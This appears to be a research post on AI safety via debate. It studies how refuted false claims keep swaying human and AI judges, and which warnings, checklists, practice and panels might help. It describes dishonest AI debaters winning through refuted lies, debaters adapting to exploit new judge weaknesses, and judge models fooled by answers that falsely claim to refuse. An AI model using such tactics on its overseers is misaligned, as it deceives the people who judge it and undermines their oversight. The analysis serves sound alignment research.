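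Forecasters eventually learn whether they were right, but people want to use AI debate for questions whose answers nobody can look up. Irving and Askell suggest starting with questions whose answers only the experimenters and debaters know, then testing whether skill at judging carries over to other subjects. They also want ways to pick good judges when the answer is unknown, such as comparing a judge's verdicts with those of other judges. But if refuted claims sway most judges, those judges will agree with one another, and the comparison will reject the few who resist. It would be safer to pick judges whose verdicts barely change when a debate includes a refuted claim.

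### Warnings before the debate

The easiest measure is to warn judges in advance that a claim can keep influencing them after they accept that it is false. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010), in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, tested such a warning on 125 psychology students, who read 14 messages about a minibus accident. An early message said the passengers were elderly people returning to a nursing home. For four of the five groups, a later message said they were not elderly. Everyone then answered questions such as why it had been difficult to get the passengers out.

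The correction alone did not significantly reduce references to the passengers' age, and adding a general warning that facts in news reports are not always checked did no better. A specific warning, which explained the continued influence effect and gave two examples, reduced these references by 53% to 63% on the questions that prompted most of them. That was about as effective as telling readers who the passengers really were, a college hockey team returning from a victory party. In a second experiment, combining the specific warning with the true explanation worked better than either alone, but the corrected claim still had some influence.

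Of the evidence on improving judges, this matches the tactic most closely, because the readers had learned that the claim was false. It suggests that telling judges "one of the debaters may be lying" is too vague to help much. The warning should probably also come before the debate. In experiments where people remember words that were never on a list, warning them beforehand works better than afterwards.

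Some other obvious instructions look less promising. According to Ecker and colleagues, earlier researchers had tried wording the correction more clearly, repeating it, telling people to read carefully and placing the correction straight after the false claim, without success. So a false claim may still sway the judge even if an honest debater refutes it promptly. Asking readers to think up another explanation themselves didn't help either.

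Warnings could also make judges too suspicious. In the earlier model, a refuted lie that keeps half its weight leaves the judge's belief in the truth at 45%. If a warning cuts the remaining weight to 30%, that belief rises to 54%. But if the warning also makes the judge discount the honest evidence by 30%, belief only reaches 49%, which wipes out more than half of the benefit. In the minibus experiment, students who got a warning remembered the true facts as well as the others did, which is mildly reassuring.

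### Written reasons and checklists

Judges could also write down their reasons before choosing a winner. *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?* (Zhuang Liu, 2018) tested this with serving trial judges in China, using material that made them dislike a defendant. Those who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by the material. Requiring judges to pause and think had a similar effect, but having somebody else write the reasons reinforced the bias. If that carries over to AI debate, a judge should not pick a winner and leave an AI assistant to write the justification.

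Judges who think for longer produce fewer verdicts for the debaters to learn from in training. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, the British institute's research agenda on human supervision of AI, asks whether giving people more time is still worthwhile despite the smaller number of verdicts. Having to explain a judgment can improve it or make it worse, depending on the task. John McMackin and Paul Slovic found that people who had to give reasons estimated the length of the Amazon River more accurately but were worse at guessing which advertisements others would like. Judging a debate seems closer to the first task, at least when the arguments are factual.

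Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, mention several other studies of whether giving reasons protects trial judges from bias. Liu's experiments concerned dislike of a defendant, some of which could well remain after an accusation is refuted, but they did not test refuted claims. Written reasons might not reveal the influence of such claims, because a judge who knows that Alice's passport objection was false won't cite it. The judge may instead write that Alaska seems simpler to arrange, which sounds sensible and may even be true, without noticing that it seems simpler only because of the objection.

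A more demanding checklist could have the judge list the claims on each side, cross out the refuted ones and whatever depended on them, and decide from what is left. In medicine, Padmanabhan Ramnarayan and colleagues found in 2006 that an online reminder system for doctors treating children cut the share of unsafe diagnostic work-ups from 45.2% to 32.7%. But that system reminded doctors of possibilities they had overlooked, whereas a debate judge has to disregard claims they remember. The trial judges who ignored evidence from a car search, perhaps by following a rule of thumb, are a better precedent, but that evidence was true, so their example doesn't show whether judges can ignore refuted claims.

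### Practice with feedback

Practice helps most when people quickly find out what they did wrong. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls settings with this kind of feedback "kind" and those without it "wicked". A tennis player sees at once where the ball lands, but an emergency room doctor rarely learns what became of a patient. Trial judges are much like that doctor, because few of their decisions are appealed and they seldom hear how the rest turned out. Their mixed record at ignoring evidence is therefore a poor guide to what practice with good feedback could achieve.

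Debate judges could practise on questions with known answers. But telling them only whether they picked the right side is poor feedback on whether a refuted claim swayed them, because a judge can be swayed and still be right, or be wrong for some other reason. They need to see how far the claim moved them.

A training exercise could do this with the plain and refuted versions of debates from the experiment proposed earlier. Nobody can judge the same debate twice with a fresh mind, so half the trainees read one version and half read the other, and the groups swap versions for the next debate. Each trainee states how likely each answer is. If one trainee gives the wrong answer an average probability of 41% when the refuted claim is present, and people who read the same debates without it give 33%, the claim moved that trainee by about eight percentage points.

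A few debates are not enough to show whether a judge's estimates consistently differ from the group's average. If a judge's estimates typically differ from that average by 20 points in either direction, their average over 20 debates will still be off by about 4.5 points, so an eight-point shift could easily be chance. Over 100 debates, the error falls to about two points.

Trainees could get quicker feedback by stating a probability three times: before the claim, after it and after the refutation. A trainee whose belief in the truth falls from 67% to 25% and then rises to only 45% has recovered half of the drop, measured in log-odds. Writing down the first number also gives the judge an estimate to return to. But the procedure makes its purpose obvious, so any improvement would have to be confirmed later in ordinary debates.

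Practice debates should also include refuted claims from the honest debater and some refutations that are wrong. If only dishonest debaters make refuted claims, trainees may learn to vote against anyone who is contradicted, and contradicting everything then becomes a good way to win.

Nobody appears to have tried this exercise. The forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* describes a loosely related experiment, in which an image classifier acted as the judge and saw only four of a picture's 36 squares. The experiment had no refuted claims, because a square can't be false. When the judge had trained on random squares and then stopped learning, a better consultant exploited it more, and the consultant's answers became less accurate on all six sets of images. The post recommends training judges on the debates they will face. Human judges should likewise practice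 on debates in which the debaters are trying hard to win.

### Votes and discussions among people

Several judges may do better than one. AISI asks whether pooling people's judgements, giving more weight to confident ones or letting people talk before they decide would improve the training signal. Carro and colleagues tested versions of all three in October 2026, collecting 507 human judgements. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about ten scientific and technological developments, in three turns of up to 100 words per debater. Participants gave an answer and a confidence score before and after reading the arguments.

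| Procedure | Right before | Right after reading | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Debate, single judges | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Debate, vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
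| Debate, then discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Only the gains for single judges and for both kinds of vote were statistically significant. Consultancy only made people more confident. Discussing the question after the debate added almost nothing.

Weighted voting reached the highest accuracy, but most of the improvement came from the debate. The researchers calculated the votes from judgements that people had made in other parts of the experiment. Individuals in that pool were right 61.3% of the time after reading a debate. A simple vote added only about one point to that, and weighting votes by confidence added about four. Judges who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right more often, 74% of the time.

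These results concern mistaken beliefs that people already held, not beliefs planted by a debater and then refuted. Weighting by confidence would backfire if a refuted claim left judges both wrong and confident. Carro and colleagues also note that their debaters defended assigned statements and did not search for the claims that judges handle worst.

### Why a vote may not help

A majority vote cancels errors that judges make independently. If seven such judges each pick the right answer 67% of the time, their majority is right 83% of the time, because four or more of them rarely err on the same debate.

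If the refuted lie keeps half its weight with every judge, each judge picks the right answer only 45% of the time, and the majority of seven does so 39% of the time. The lie raises the dishonest debater's chance of winning by 22 percentage points against one judge and 44 against the panel. If the lie keeps only 30% of its weight, the panel is still usually right, but the increase is still about 13 points against one judge and 24 against the panel. Irving and Askell made the same general point with Condorcet's jury theorem, which implies that majority voting makes judgement that is slightly better than chance much more accurate, and judgement that is slightly worse than chance even less accurate.

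Residual influence seems to be mostly an error that judges share. The experiments on jurors and news readers measured an average shift towards the claim, which voting can't cancel. But judges also differ in which claims sway them. One may have trouble forgetting an absurd number and another an ugly accusation. If a claim sways only two judges in seven, the other five can outvote them, so a varied panel should make the tactic harder, because a debater has to find a claim that works on most of its members.

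### Panels of AI models

In Carro and colleagues' study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the small model Gemma 3 4B's fell from 72% to 48%.

The researchers also told some judges to start from a correct or a mistaken belief about the topic. After a debate, Claude Sonnet 4 judges that started with the mistaken belief were right less often (8%, down from 13%), while those that started with the correct one improved slightly. Other models corrected themselves more, especially Gemini 2.5 Pro. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information, and less when the judge has to revise a belief. If so, judges may have trouble discarding refuted claims, since that means revising a belief. But these judges were instructed to answer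 from an assigned point of view, so they may have kept some mistaken beliefs because they were following instructions. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on COVID-19 claims, AI judges given personas did better with debate than people did (78.5% against 70.1%).

Having a panel of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 vote brought no significant gain, and seven copies did no better than three. When three copies had to reach a consensus, discussion lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. Judges tended to switch to the majority view. When consensus was required, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 54% of the time, compared with 5% for those in the majority. When it was not required, the figures were 25% and 8%.

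Drifting to the majority did harm partly because the researchers had arranged for half the panels to start with a mistaken majority. A judge who alone held the right answer also gave way more often than one who alone held the wrong answer (26% against 18%). In panels that mixed different models and personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion among seven judges raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. It isn't clear whether the models or the personas made the difference, and nobody tested voting on the mixed panels.

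A refuted claim could do more damage when judges discuss a debate than when they vote independently. If the claim leaves two of three judges leaning the wrong way, the third may join them without having been swayed by it. Independent votes from a mixed panel therefore look safer than discussion, although that combination is untested.

### AI judges that can forget

An AI judge has a clear advantage over a human one because designers can erase its memory of a refuted claim by restarting it on a transcript with the claim removed. They also have to delete any notes the judge took, because the notes may preserve a conclusion it drew while the claim still seemed true. Restarting doesn't undo anything the judge learned through training on earlier debates.

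Erasing the claim also lets designers measure its influence on a single verdict. Suppose a judge gives the right answer a probability of 58% when it reads the full transcript and 67% when it reads the edited one. The refuted claim has lowered that probability by nine percentage points, and designers can use the second verdict and penalise the debater who made it. With human judges, they could only estimate such an effect across many people.

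However, AI judges have other weaknesses that forgetting doesn't fix. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 models which of two answers to a sensitive request was safer. The answers were identical except that one began with an apology, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version by 97 percentage points, while Command R preferred the plain one by 49. When models compared answers that differed in content, an apology shifted the results by at most 15 points, but swapping the order of the answers shifted them by up to 29. Larger models were not consistently more robust, and panels of models reduced the problem without removing it.

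In one example, the answer opens with an apology and a statement that it can't respond to a request for conspiracy-theory tweets, then supplies them. The tweets show that statement to be false, yet statements like it made most of the judges rate an answer as safer. This resembles an unretractable claim, but nobody checked whether the judges had noticed the contradiction. The judges were also older models, and newer ones may do better.

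Agreement with human ratings did not reliably predict which models would resist such tricks. Designers who choose an AI judge for its accuracy alone could therefore end up with one that is easy to exploit. They should also compare its verdicts on debates with and without a refuted claim.

### Debaters adapt to better judges

The main objection to improving judges is that the debaters keep learning. If practice teaches judges to disregard refuted accusations, the debaters' training may lead them to use absurd numbers or insinuating questions instead. A human judge might work through a hundred practice debates, while a training run can contain many thousands, so the debaters have far more chances to find a new weakness than the judge has to correct one.

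Some evidence suggests that a more capable judge does not solve the problem. In Zhou (2026), *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, a model trained on its own verdicts, without reference answers, learned to produce answers that were more convincing but no more correct, even though the judge was as capable as the model it judged. Kenton and colleagues compared a weakened judge that heard a rebuttal with a stronger judge that did not. The weakened judge's verdicts started out less reliable, but both judges' verdicts deteriorated at about the same rate. A better judge may therefore take longer to become unreliable but still get worse. According to the write-up of the image experiment, even a judge with the best possible training may rate some false claims above the truth, because it can't check everything.

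Training can remove a debater's incentive to lie even if refuted claims still sway the judge a little. Suppose a dishonest debater could win 40% of debates with its best truthful argument. A lie that keeps half its weight with the judge after being refuted wins 55%, so the debater does better by lying. If training the judge cuts the remaining weight to a tenth, the lie wins only 37%, and the debater does better by telling the truth. Lying would still be the better strategy if the debater could find another false claim that wins more than 40%.

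Experiments on trained judges should therefore include debaters who have practised against those same judges. Irving and Askell warned in 2019 that honesty might appear to win only because the liars hadn't learned to lie well. Researchers could also leave one kind of claim, such as false numbers, out of the judges' training and test whether judges who learned to resist accusations also resist that kind. If they don't, they have learned to recognise particular tricks, and debaters can switch to others.

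Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues note in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that researchers have rarely applied what psychology knows about biased judgement to the rating of open-ended text. AISI knows of no experiments on how small changes to the input affect oversight methods with human participants, and calls for some. Adding a false claim together with a sound refutation is one such change, and it should leave the verdict almost unchanged. Designers could test this throughout a training run, using the debaters' newest claims on questions with known answers, and pause the run if the verdicts begin to shift.
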